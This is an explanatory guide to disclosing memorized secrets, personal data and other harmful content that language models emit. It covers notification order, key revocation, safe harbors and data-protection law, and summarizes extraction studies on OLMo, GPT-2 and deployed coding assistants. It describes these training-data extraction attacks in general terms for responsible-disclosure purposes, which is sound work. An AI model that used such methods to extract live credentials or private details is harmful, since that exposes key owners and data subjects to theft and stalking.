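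A finder who sees an image of this kind should stop, because saving it, taking a screenshot, forwarding it or running the prompt again could each be a further offense. The report should go to the police or a national hotline, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A written note of the product, time and conversation identifier is enough to start with. The browser or app may have saved a copy automatically, and the hotline or a lawyer can advise on what to do about it. The image should not go in an ordinary flaw report. FLARE-AI begins with a question about abuse material and directs the reporter to the authorities instead. Few of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offered guidance on abuse material.

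Hazardous details are usually lawful to read, which makes it easier for a finder to go too far in confirming a leak. Someone who sees part of a dangerous procedure can increase the danger by asking for the rest to confirm that the model has memorized it. A complete procedure is more dangerous than a partial or faulty one, and an attacker would also ask the model to fill the gaps or correct the errors. Each answer leaves another copy in the chat history and the developer's logs. Few finders could judge whether the details are right, and showing them to a knowledgeable friend exposes another person to them.

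The finder can write a useful report by describing the subject in general terms and giving the time and the conversation's identifier. Specialists at the developer can then find the output and assess it. If it matters whether the model memorized the text, the finder can search for a harmless sentence already on the screen.

### What safe harbors protect

Questioning the model has legal risks too, because the terms of service may forbid the finder's tests. The Department of Justice won't prosecute people merely for breaking the terms of a public web service, but it regards them as unauthorized once they have received a clear written order to stop. The developer can still close the account or sue for breach of contract. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), dozens of American and British researchers who were asked about legal risk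 named contracts far more often than anti-hacking laws. Some had found flaws and kept them secret out of fear. One of them reported refusing a stranger's offer of a life-changing sum for the collection of secret flaws.

A safe harbor is a promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that AI companies implicitly threatened to ban outsiders who exposed safety flaws. Earlier that year, Longpre and others had proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would voluntarily promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practice (a legal safe harbor) and not to close the researcher's account (a technical one). The most important condition was that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, which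 it was under the terms Meta and Anthropic then offered. A follow-up proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), added a standard report form and rules of conduct, such as doing no harm to users and safeguarding privacy.

Companies have since adopted parts of this. IBM (2025) uses most of the Justice Department's definition of good faith but also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM, which could lead to a dispute if a researcher publishes something that embarrasses the company. OpenAI invites good-faith reports and refers researchers to the detailed rules of its bug bounty program, which pays for some reports. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs such programs for others, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that organizations can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it covers people who study unintended behavior and outputs, which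 would seem to include memorized text. Under HackerOne's general safe harbor terms, the two sides settle disputes over good faith by looking to common best practices in security research. That is closer to the 2024 proposal than letting the company decide, though the terms don't provide for an independent judge.

These promises don't cover everything a finder of memorized content needs. A developer can authorize tests of its own model, but it can't authorize anyone to enter the account that a leaked key opens. It also can't waive the rights of the people whose data come out, bind a data protection regulator or make it legal to possess abuse material. HackerOne says that some privacy laws don't make clear what counts as a reportable data breach, and it hopes only that explicit authorization may help distinguish research from a breach. A finder who plans systematic tests should therefore read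 the terms and get legal advice first, though researchers warned Pisaniello and colleagues that a university's lawyers are there to protect the university.

### A sample evidence record

Good records reduce the need for further testing. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, because one model may run in a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and because local laws differ. The record below uses an invented key and assistant. The finder told the issuer first and began counting how often the key appeared only after it had been revoked, when further copies could do no harm.

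| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected item | Cloud access key, 40 characters |
| Model and version | ExampleCoder 3.2, version number copied from the settings page |
| Date and time | First seen December 1, 2026, 14:05 UTC; repeat tests December 3 |
| Access route | Code editor plug-in, paid personal account, used in Canada, web search off |
| Attempts | 50 new sessions with the same request; the same string appeared in 4 |
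| Masked string | EXKY, then 34 hidden characters, then Q2 |
| Checks | Format fits; a 12-character fragment appears in one public repository; the issuer confirmed the key; no login by the finder |
| Already informed | Issuer, December 1; nothing published |

Four appearances in 50 attempts is a rate of 8%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

The record omits the full key, which the finder sends only to the issuer, through whatever secure channel it offers. It also omits the account owner's name, any unmasked screenshot and the prompt, though the developer can request the prompt. Recording how the key was found also helps, because bounty programs are wary of stolen secrets. Leon and Ayrey observe that paying for stolen secrets would reward theft, and that keys from public code are less problematic to report.

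If the developer needs to check that it sees the same key, the finder can send a cryptographic hash of the key, which is a fixed-length fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover a key of 40 random characters from its hash. Hashing doesn't protect a phone number, because a computer can hash every possible number within minutes and find the match.

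## Who should be told when a model emits a working credential?

The programmer now has a masked record of the key and good reason to think it is real. Whom she should write to first depends on what each recipient could do. The key's owner, the company whose folders she saw, can *rotate* it, which means creating a new key, moving every program that uses the old one to the new one, and then disabling the old one. The issuer can *revoke* it, so that it stops working whether or not the owner has a replacement ready. The developer of her coding assistant can only make the key harder to obtain.

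In most cases, the finder should tell the key's issuer first. The owner can replace the key with the least disruption, because only the owner knows which programs depend on it, but a finder seldom knows who the owner is. The programmer identified the owner by running a script, which she shouldn't do again. The issuer is easier to identify, since many keys begin with a prefix that only one service uses, and the code around them usually names the service. The issuer also knows which customer holds the key and can pass on a warning.

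### What revocation changes

A calculation with made-up figures shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the assistant answers $N$ = 20 million prompts a day and emits the key in one answer out of every 5 million, so $p = 1/5{,}000{,}000$. The expected number of users who receive the key each day is

$$Np = 4.$$

If the programmer tells only the developer, the developer may take 30 days to install an output filter that catches 90% of these answers. The assistant gives out the working key about 120 times before the filter is in place and another 12 times in the next 30 days. If she instead tells the issuer, and it revokes the key a day later, the assistant gives out the key about 4 times before it becomes harmless. Revocation also shuts out people who copied the key from the original web page, which no change to the assistant can do.

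Telling the developer matters more when the model has memorized many keys. If it has memorized 200 working keys and emits each one four times a day, users receive working keys 800 times a day. Revoking one key reduces that to 796, while a developer's filter that blocks 90% of them reduces it to 80. The developer should therefore hear about the extraction flaw even if the issuer has already revoked the key that revealed it.

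### How issuers hear about leaked keys

GitHub, the largest host of public code, automatically notifies participating issuers when it finds their keys in that code. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* explains that an issuer supplies a pattern that matches its keys, and GitHub searches public code for strings that fit. When it finds one, it sends the issuer the string, the type of key and usually the address of the page. GitHub signs these messages so that the issuer can recognize forgeries. It recommends that issuers treat every secret it reports as public and compromised.

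The issuer checks the string and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the customer. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that alerts about public code go straight to the issuer because it can act immediately. For private code, which fewer people can see, GitHub alerts the repository administrators instead. Some services require two strings together, and GitHub alerts their issuers only when both appear in the same file. If a model emits only one, the finder should still report it, since another user may receive the other.

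Secret scanning covers code on GitHub, not chatbots' answers. If the page that the model learned from has disappeared, or was never on GitHub, the issuer may hear of the leak only from the finder. The finder can trigger the revocation of GitHub's own access tokens. GitHub's *Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (2025) announced a service that lets anyone submit exposed personal tokens, and in March 2026 GitHub extended it to tokens that applications use (GitHub, 2026). The service requires no login and accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour. According to GitHub's *Revocation*, people can submit tokens found "on GitHub or elsewhere", which would include a chatbot's answer. If a token is valid, GitHub revokes it automatically and emails the owner.

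Most issuers don't offer outsiders such a direct route, so the finder has to write to the issuer's security staff. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, takes reports of exposed credentials by email and provides an encryption key for sensitive messages.

A finder should never report a key in a public forum or bug tracker. Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes a test in which an engineer deliberately published an AWS key with very limited access on GitHub. AWS restricted the key 67 seconds later. Thirteen seconds after that, somebody was using it to look around the account, and AWS's warning email arrived about half a minute later. Thieves probably find a key more slowly when a model emits it to one user at a time, but posting it publicly would remove that delay.

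### How long leaked keys keep working

A model's training data may be years old, so a memorized key is dangerous only if nobody has replaced it since. Leaked keys often go unreplaced for years. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) followed a set of secrets that worked when the company found them in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% did a year later. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on August 10, 2026, and 88% still worked. The median age of the working keys was five years.

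Both companies sell tools that find leaked secrets, and both started from keys they had already confirmed as live. Their percentages therefore don't apply to unconfirmed strings, but they suggest that a real key from old training data has a good chance of still working.

Owners who take down the page that exposed a key often wrongly assume they are safe. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* tracked 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub for 31 days, and 74% were still valid at the end. More than half of the developers who removed the exposed file never rotated the key. Almost all revocations happened within the first three days, so a finder who has told only the owner and has heard nothing after three days should tell the issuer.

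A warning from the issuer doesn't always work either. According to ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026), Truffle Security found 7,590 active user accounts with leaked AWS keys, and AWS had already restricted 929 of them. In 112 cases, AWS had flagged the key at least three years earlier and notified the owner, who apparently did nothing.

### Revoking a key without its owner's consent

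Revoking a key breaks every program that still uses it. A shop may stop taking payments, or a backup may fail without anyone noticing. GitGuardian blames the low rate of rotation on fear of such outages. GitHub can't reactivate a token once it has been revoked. When GitHub first let users report compromised tokens from a scanning alert, its *Secret scanning* (2024) advised them to contact the owner if possible and to consider rotating the token first. That is good advice for someone who manages the repository and can see whose token it is, but a stranger who got the token from a chatbot usually can't tell who owns it.

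AWS quarantines an exposed key, which blocks some actions that could create resources or expose data but leaves the key working to avoid disrupting the customer's systems. AWS also opens a support case and notifies the customer, who is supposed to replace the key.

Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, calls this policy wrong in a column for The Register, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *AWS security makes an inscrutable choice*. He grants that deactivating a key may break the customer's systems until the customer replaces it, but argues that a thief could do far worse. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* lists some actions he thinks a quarantined key still permits, including running commands on the customer's machines, switching off the activity log and deleting the audit trail. A thief could also fill the customer's storage with files that not even AWS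 can remove early without deleting the whole account. The Next Web notes that Quinn is interpreting a published policy and hasn't demonstrated an attack.

Quinn's argument is stronger when the owner doesn't respond. The owner can see an outage and end it by installing a new key, but a theft may go unnoticed and nobody can undo it. The 112 keys that spent at least three years in quarantine also suggest that a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. But AWS's caution is reasonable for the first few hours. An issuer can see what a key is doing, and if a hospital's systems depend on it, a phone call before revocation may prevent harm.

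The finder can't see any of this, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the issuer when the issuer is willing to make it. Submitting a GitHub token, however, is in effect a decision to revoke it. If the finder already knows the token's owner and can reach them the same day, it's worth giving them a chance to rotate it first. Otherwise the finder should submit it at once.

### The order of notification

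| Order | Recipient | What it can do | What the finder should send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issuer | Revoke or restrict the key and warn the owner | The full key, through a secure channel |
| 2 | Owner, if known | Rotate the key and check the account for misuse | The last few characters, and when and where the key appeared |
| 3 | Developer, and the deployer if different | Make the output rarer and look for other memorized keys | The masked key, the model version and how often the key appeared |

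The finder can send all these messages on the same day. The order matters when the finder has time for only one, or when waiting for a reply to one would delay the next. The finder shouldn't wait for the developer to reproduce the leak before telling the issuer. The programmer, who knows the company's name, can write to its security contact as soon as she has written to the issuer. She should mention that her script listed the company's folders, so that its staff don't mistake her access for an attack.

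Some credentials have no outside issuer. Only the company that runs a database can change its password, and only the holder of a private encryption key can replace it. In these cases, the finder should tell the owner first. The finder may be able to identify the owner from the surrounding text, because the line of code that connects to a database usually includes the server's address. If the address leads only to a hosting company, that company can forward the message, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC may help if it doesn't. Such credentials may be common, since GitGuardian reports that no automated check exists for 46% of critical leaked secrets, which are mostly generic ones such as passwords and private keys.

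### Reaching thousands of owners

Writing to each owner becomes impractical when a finder has thousands of keys. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security found 11,908 live secrets across 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that AI developers use for training. About 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. One WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains, and such repetition makes memorization more likely.

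Truffle Security found these secrets in a dataset, so its scan shows what a model might have learned, not what any model emits. Leon names DeepSeek because its developer, like others, trains on Common Crawl, but he offers no evidence that DeepSeek trained on this archive. Developers also filter and deduplicate web pages before training, which would have removed some of the keys and many of the copies.

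Truffle Security contacted the issuers whose customers were most affected, instead of writing to about 12,000 website owners. It would have had to explain to most of the owners what a secret is and persuade them to replace it, and it expected mail providers to treat so many messages as spam. Together, Truffle Security and the issuers revoked or rotated several thousand keys. Leon doesn't say what happened to the rest.

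In 2026, Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reported a far larger scan, which found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One key had reached 1,131 of those datasets after somebody pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in a public collection of chats. Revoking that key would disable every copy without anyone having to delete it from each dataset.

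Truffle Security wrote to both the people affected and their providers about the most dangerous keys, and again worked mainly through issuers for the rest. Ayrey wants more issuers to offer bulk revocation and writes that without it the keys are "just a spreadsheet nobody can act on". He adds that Hugging Face already scans new uploads and emails the author when it finds a working secret, but that many authors don't act on the email. Truffle Security does write to owners when they are easier to identify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* quotes it as saying it was notifying every owner it could identify in its AWS study.

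### Two OLMo models and a report to their developer

Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, tested what models emit after training on public code. They compared two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), which also publishes the training data, called Dolma. For the second release, Ai2 switched to a code collection whose creators had worked hard to remove email addresses and keys. Dolma then contained 65% fewer code snippets with keys and 91% fewer with email addresses. Snippets with phone numbers rose by 16%, probably because nobody had filtered for them.

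The researchers tested separately whether the models disclosed training data unasked and whether an attacker could extract it. For the first test, they gave the models 7,973 ordinary programming and mathematics prompts and checked the answers for email addresses, phone numbers and keys from the training data. For the second, they wrote 9,711 prompts that imitated an attacker who already knew part of the training data, and counted an attempt as a success only if the model produced the exact item targeted.

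| Prompts that produced sensitive data at least once in ten attempts | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-v1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate | About 1.87% | 2.41% |

With one attempt per prompt, the rates were at most 0.05% for unasked disclosure and 0.63% for deliberate disclosure. The newer model was thus less likely to disclose a key to a user who hadn't asked for one, but more likely to disclose one to an attacker. With the most effective style of prompt, it even emitted keys more often than the older model, although its training data contained fewer of them, so cleaning the data evidently doesn't reduce every risk in proportion.

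The researchers warn that each subgroup contains at most a few dozen successes. Some of the increase may also come from differences in the prompts, because they built each model's deliberate prompts from that model's own training data.

Neither model emitted a key unasked. That is reassuring for one user, but it is weak evidence about a popular product. With no keys found in 7,973 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a product handling 20 million prompts would emit about 7,500 keys every day if it received that many prompts daily. The true rate may well be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that, and a commercial assistant may behave quite differently from a small open model.

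Because the material was already public, Rabin and colleagues considered whether they needed to tell anyone. They decided that collecting it in one dataset and training a model on it created new ways for it to leak, so they wrote to Ai2's address for safety reports. Ai2 promptly acknowledged the message and said it would plan measures against such leaks in later releases of the dataset.

The paper doesn't mention any contact with the issuers of the keys. Ai2 was the right organization to tell about leak rates, but it couldn't revoke the keys. It also didn't remove all of them from its data afterwards. In 2026, Ayrey found 28,110 live keys across the Dolma family, including some in Dolma 3, a later release.

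### Keys from three deployed systems

Researchers have been extracting secrets from coding models for years. In 2023, Niu and colleagues extracted personal data and secrets, including passwords, from Codex, a model used in GitHub Copilot. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested six code models with 18 types of secret. Nie and colleagues used the token probabilities of open-weight models to tell memorized keys from invented ones. In 2025, Han and colleagues automated the search for personal details in open and commercial code models.

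In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues extended this work to models whose text output is all an outsider can see. In a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned three open models on code containing keys for five services, with 100 keys per service. Averaged over the services, their best results recovered 35 of the 100 keys from each of two models and 49 from the third. Taking each model's most likely answer recovered 28, 30 and 44. On average, only 2% to 24% of the plausible strings their method produced were real keys, depending on the service. Since the researchers had just trained the models on these keys, the experiment doesn't give a leak rate for commercial products.

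They also tested three deployed systems. Qwen3-27B returned two keys for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. All six strings matched public code on GitHub, so the models probably didn't invent them, but the keys weren't tested live, so the paper doesn't show whether any still worked. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't estimate how often the systems leak keys.

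The paper describes its examples as "masked and disclosed responsibly" and explains that the researchers hid the middle of each key and kept the raw output private. It doesn't mention telling the keys' owners, the keys' issuers or the developers of the three systems, though the researchers may have done so. Masking hides the keys from the paper's readers, but anyone who gets the same answers from the models or finds the same pages on GitHub can still see them in full. Five of the six keys were for DeepSeek and the other was for Google, so telling the issuers would have taken two messages, and telling the developers three more.

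## Who should be told when a model emits personal data?

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2 to produce one person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number. They told both the person and OpenAI, GPT-2's developer, before publishing. Their procedure is an early precedent for disclosing a leak of personal data, though parts of it are hard to repeat on a larger scale.

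### The GPT-2 study

The researchers generated 600,000 samples, selected 1,800 that looked memorized and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training data, so they also sent all 1,800 to the company, which checked them against the data. The researchers counted 604 as memorized. Most were impersonal text such as news, error logs and licenses, but 46 samples named individuals outside the news, 32 contained contact details of people or companies, and 15 contained pseudonyms. A sample could belong to more than one group.

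The researchers chose GPT-2 to limit the harm, since the model was already public and its training text came from public web pages, but they still saw a privacy problem. The person in their example had posted contact details for a software project, and a chatbot might give those details to a stranger who had asked about something else. The researchers call this a breach of *contextual integrity*, the principle that information should stay within the setting for which someone shared it.

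Before publication, the research team told one person that the paper would show a partly masked version of their details, and received permission. The team also masked the personal details in its other examples. Carlini's (2020) blog post about the study, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, says the team followed up with "individuals" whose details the model emitted. The paper mentions contacting only one person, so it's unclear how many of the others heard from the team.

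The published example includes the prompt, and anyone can download GPT-2, so a determined reader could recover the masked details. The person's permission therefore mattered more than the masking. The researchers acknowledge that masking is an incomplete remedy, because announcing the weakness lets others repeat the attack.

Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at OpenAI, and the company searched its own training data for the team. Few outsiders who find personal data in a model's output can expect that much help from its developer.

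### When contact helps and when it harms

Asking one person for permission takes a few emails, but asking thousands could take months. If a finder had 5,000 names and needed 15 minutes to find each person's current address, the search alone would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of full-time work. The finder would also end up with a more accurate and more dangerous list than the one the model emitted.

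A warning can do harm even when there is only one person to warn. A letter to an old address may reveal the person's diagnosis to the new occupant. An email to a shared family account may reveal a pseudonym to a relative. A message that links the pseudonym to a real name confirms a connection the model may only have inferred. People who have moved to escape a violent partner may be frightened to learn that a stranger has found them. Many recipients will also assume an email is a scam if it comes from an unknown researcher and quotes their phone number.

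It is worth telling the person whose data was emitted when they can act on the news, such as by changing a phone number, alerting an employer or making a legal demand that only they can make. The first message should identify the product that emitted the data and the kind of data it was, without repeating the data. If the finder doesn't have a safe and current address for the person, it's better to ask the developer or a regulator to pass on the warning than to search for one.

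Telling people about a leak is separate from getting their permission to publish. A finder needs a real person's agreement to use them as a published example, but doesn't need anyone's permission to publish only counts and invented examples.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, even when nobody is using it. A person could then demand that their data be erased from the model, and a company that runs a downloaded copy might have its own duties. If the weights contain no personal data, the person's rights apply only to the product's inputs and outputs.

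The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The test for whether someone is identifiable considers all the means of identifying them that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this test to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates the national regulators, concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. It reasoned that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that encoded information can still relate to a person. Under the opinion, a regulator should accept a model as anonymous only if, for every data subject, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody using reasonable means could extract the person's data directly from the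 model, and an insignificant likelihood that a query would produce the data, whether or not the user intended it.

A low average leak rate isn't enough to pass this test. A model fails if it readily emits one person's number, even if it leaks nothing about ten million others. The developer has to document its case, and showing that the model resists known attacks doesn't prove that it resists others. An output filter may not be enough either, since the EDPB wants regulators to consider people who get direct access to the model. Someone who gets a private person's memorized number by asking an ordinary question therefore has serious evidence that the model isn't anonymous. But the EDPB sets no numerical threshold and leaves each case to the national regulators.

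Five months earlier, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg had taken the opposite view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) points out that a model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only numbers that describe how such fragments relate to one another, and in the DPA's view neither the fragments nor the numbers contain information about a particular Mia Müller.

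Hamburg's second argument is that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, money or labor. The authority argued that extraction attacks require expertise and a copy of the training data for comparison, and that they may be illegal in Germany. It cited Denmark's regulator, which had concluded in 2023 that a model, like a statistical report, contains no personal data.

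The argument about fragments isn't persuasive on its own, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as numbers. Hamburg anticipated a similar objection about encryption and replied that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. But a leak can harm Mia Müller even if it reveals only part of the training set. According to PPC Land's *Study*, a trade-press report, researchers who dispute Hamburg's view hold that the encoding format is "irrelevant".

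The argument about effort is more convincing for elaborate attacks than for leaks that users come across by accident. A stalker can call a phone number that a model emits without first proving that the model memorized it, which a researcher would need the training data to do.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as what identifies the person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on how likely users of a particular application are to enter such a prompt. If they are reasonably likely to, it does. The same weights might then hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a factory's maintenance tool. In September 2025, the Court of Justice took a comparable approach to pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. It held that such records can be personal data for an organization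 that can identify the people, but not necessarily for other recipients.

### Decisions since the EDPB's opinion

Hamburg's authority may have abandoned its thesis. In May 2025, its commissioner spoke at a hearing in Cologne, where a consumer group was trying to stop Meta from training models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess*, based on accounts from two people who were there, that the commissioner dropped his earlier view during the hearing. One of the two was involved on the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes don't record what the commissioner said. The court allowed the training. Two months later, the BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection commissioner, stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a public consultation on the problem.

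In copyright cases, courts have looked more closely at what model weights contain. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court reasoned that OpenAI's models physically contained song lyrics because users could extract them. On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno and rejected its defense that weights hold only mathematical patterns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* noted in August 2026 that the Suno judgment wasn't final and that the OpenAI case was on appeal.

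In Getty's case against Stability AI, an English court held that the weights of an image generator had never contained a copy of Getty's works. But Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the judge accepted that models can memorize images and found that Getty hadn't shown it for any of the works at issue. The English and German rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. None of these copyright rulings binds a data protection regulator, because copyright law and the GDPR apply different tests, but the Munich findings make it harder to maintain that weights hold only general patterns.

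EU lawmakers don't seem about to settle the matter. The European Commission has proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

ICLE argues from American law that the status of the weights is the wrong question. It reasons that federal privacy statutes regulate what particular organizations do with identifiable information, so a model creates legal risk when it discloses something, not when it is only able to. Hamburg reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, and also insists that the GDPR applies in full to a product's output. Because the finder of a leak is reporting an output, they can ask the developer to stop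 it without first settling the status of the weights. That status becomes important if the person concerned wants the data removed from the model itself.

### Is a leak a "personal data breach"?

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, among other harms. Under Article 33, a controller that becomes aware of a breach must notify its regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well.

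A chatbot that gives a stranger someone's address has disclosed it, usually by accident. The definition of a breach doesn't require an attacker, and regulators already apply it to letters sent to the wrong recipient. Developers train models to withhold private details and add filters for the same purpose. When the details come out anyway, at least one of these measures has failed, and that looks like a failure of security.

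The contrary argument rests on the words "breach of security". A model that continues text is doing what its developer built it to do, and nobody has bypassed any security measure. If the developer had no right to train on the address or to let the model repeat it, the processing was unlawful from the start, and the GDPR has other remedies for that. A broad reading could also overwhelm regulators with reports, since a popular product might emit a real person's details every few minutes. And if the address is on a public web page, the model may have disclosed little that was confidential.

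No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a model's output of personal data counts as a data breach. The argument that it does is stronger when a specific safeguard has failed or the data were never public. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient letters and the model reveals one patient's diagnosis to another, the disclosure is hard to distinguish from a misdirected letter. The hospital should probably notify both the regulator and the patient whose diagnosis was revealed. A general chatbot that repeats a professor's office number from a university website hardly puts the professor at risk, even if this is a breach. A private person's old home address falls between these cases, and whether to notify anyone may depend on who is looking for that person.

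The finder's message can start the controller's time limit for reporting a breach. Regulators generally consider a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. A report that gives the product, the time, the kind of data and the number of successful attempts leaves much less room for a long investigation than a vague email about "privacy problems". If the deployer is the controller and the developer only processes data on its behalf, the developer has to inform the deployer without undue delay, so the finder should write to both.

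The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax these duties by requiring controllers to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and by giving them 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). Regulators might then never hear about the old home address. For now, the 72-hour rule remains in force.

### The American rules

American breach laws fit memorized data less well. Every state has one, and most apply only to listed combinations of data. California's law, for example, covers a name together with an item such as a Social Security number, a medical record or a bank account number with its access code. It doesn't cover a name with a street address, a phone number and an email address, as in the GPT-2 example. The law also requires that an unauthorized person acquired computerized data that a business owns, licenses or maintains, which again raises the question about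 weights. Since January 2026, when the law applies, the business must notify affected residents within 30 days.

Federal law leaves similar gaps. ICLE finds that each of the main statutes binds a particular kind of organization, such as hospitals, lenders, credit bureaus or services for children. None of them covers a company that trains a general-purpose model on web text, though a hospital that uses the model to answer patients is covered.

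California has gone further than the federal government by stating, in a 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy act, that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the act excludes much publicly available information, so it may not help people whose details the developer took from an open web page.

### What the person can demand

The data subject has legal powers that the finder lacks. Under the GDPR, she can ask a controller to give her a copy of her data (Article 15), correct errors in it (Article 16) and, in many circumstances, erase it (Article 17). The controller normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It may refuse erasure where, for example, freedom of expression requires keeping the information available, so a politician will have a weaker claim than a private citizen.

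These rights are hard to apply to a model, because its developer can't list everything it might output about a person. Hamburg's solution is to apply them to a product's inputs and outputs. The developer can then comply by suppressing an answer, even though the passage stays in the weights.

Developers have mostly taken this approach. When Italy's regulator made OpenAI change its practices in 2023, the company began letting people ask it to erase inaccurate information but said that correcting it was technically impossible. OpenAI now offers a form for requesting the removal of personal details from ChatGPT's answers and weighs each request against the public's interest in the information. It sometimes blocks a person's name, which can also suppress harmless answers about that person or others with the same name.

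The Austrian privacy group noyb has challenged this approach. In April 2024, it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about him.

In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had claimed that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. Jansen recounts in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the story was false but included the man's full name and real elements of his life. In October 2026, more than a year and a half later, the case was with Ireland's regulator.

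Both complaints concern false statements, and at least the murder story was invented. If a model has memorized someone's real address, that person has nothing to correct and will want the address erased instead. Full erasure may be harder to obtain, because a developer can suppress the address in one product while the same weights run in others.

The finder can make such a request much easier. The person has probably never seen the model's answer and may be unable to reproduce it, and a developer will want to know which prompt produced it. Once the finder has verified the person's identity, it makes sense to give her the relevant part of the record, including the prompt and the unmasked text about her. The finder should first remove anything about other people.

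### What regulators have penalized

People often cite the South Korean chatbot Iruda as an example of a model that leaked its training data. Scatter Lab, a startup, released it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old woman and suspended it about three weeks later, after users noticed it repeating what looked like real names and addresses. The company had built Iruda using private messages people had submitted to its other apps, including one that analyzed couples' conversations for signs of affection.

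South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, in April 2021. It found that the company had trained its chatbot Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Users of the company's apps had agreed to let their data be used to develop new services, but the Commission held that this didn't cover a chatbot they couldn't have expected.

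Scatter Lab, however, had built a separate database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and Iruda chose its replies from that database rather than generating them from its weights. The case is therefore evidence about retrieval, not memorization, but the Commission's reasoning about consent would apply equally to a model that had memorized the messages.

Regulators have also punished an AI developer for not reporting a breach, though this too was a different kind of leak. On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report within 24 hours that the bug had exposed 687 Korean users. Italy's regulator fined the company €15 million in December 2024 for several violations, including failing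 to notify the regulator of the breach and training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI challenged that fine in court.

In these cases, the regulators could point to a stored database or a failure between user sessions, so they didn't have to decide whether a memorized passage counts as stored data or whether emitting it counts as a breach. A finder who reports a memorized address to a regulator may be raising a new legal question, and will probably wait a long time for an answer.

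### The order of notification

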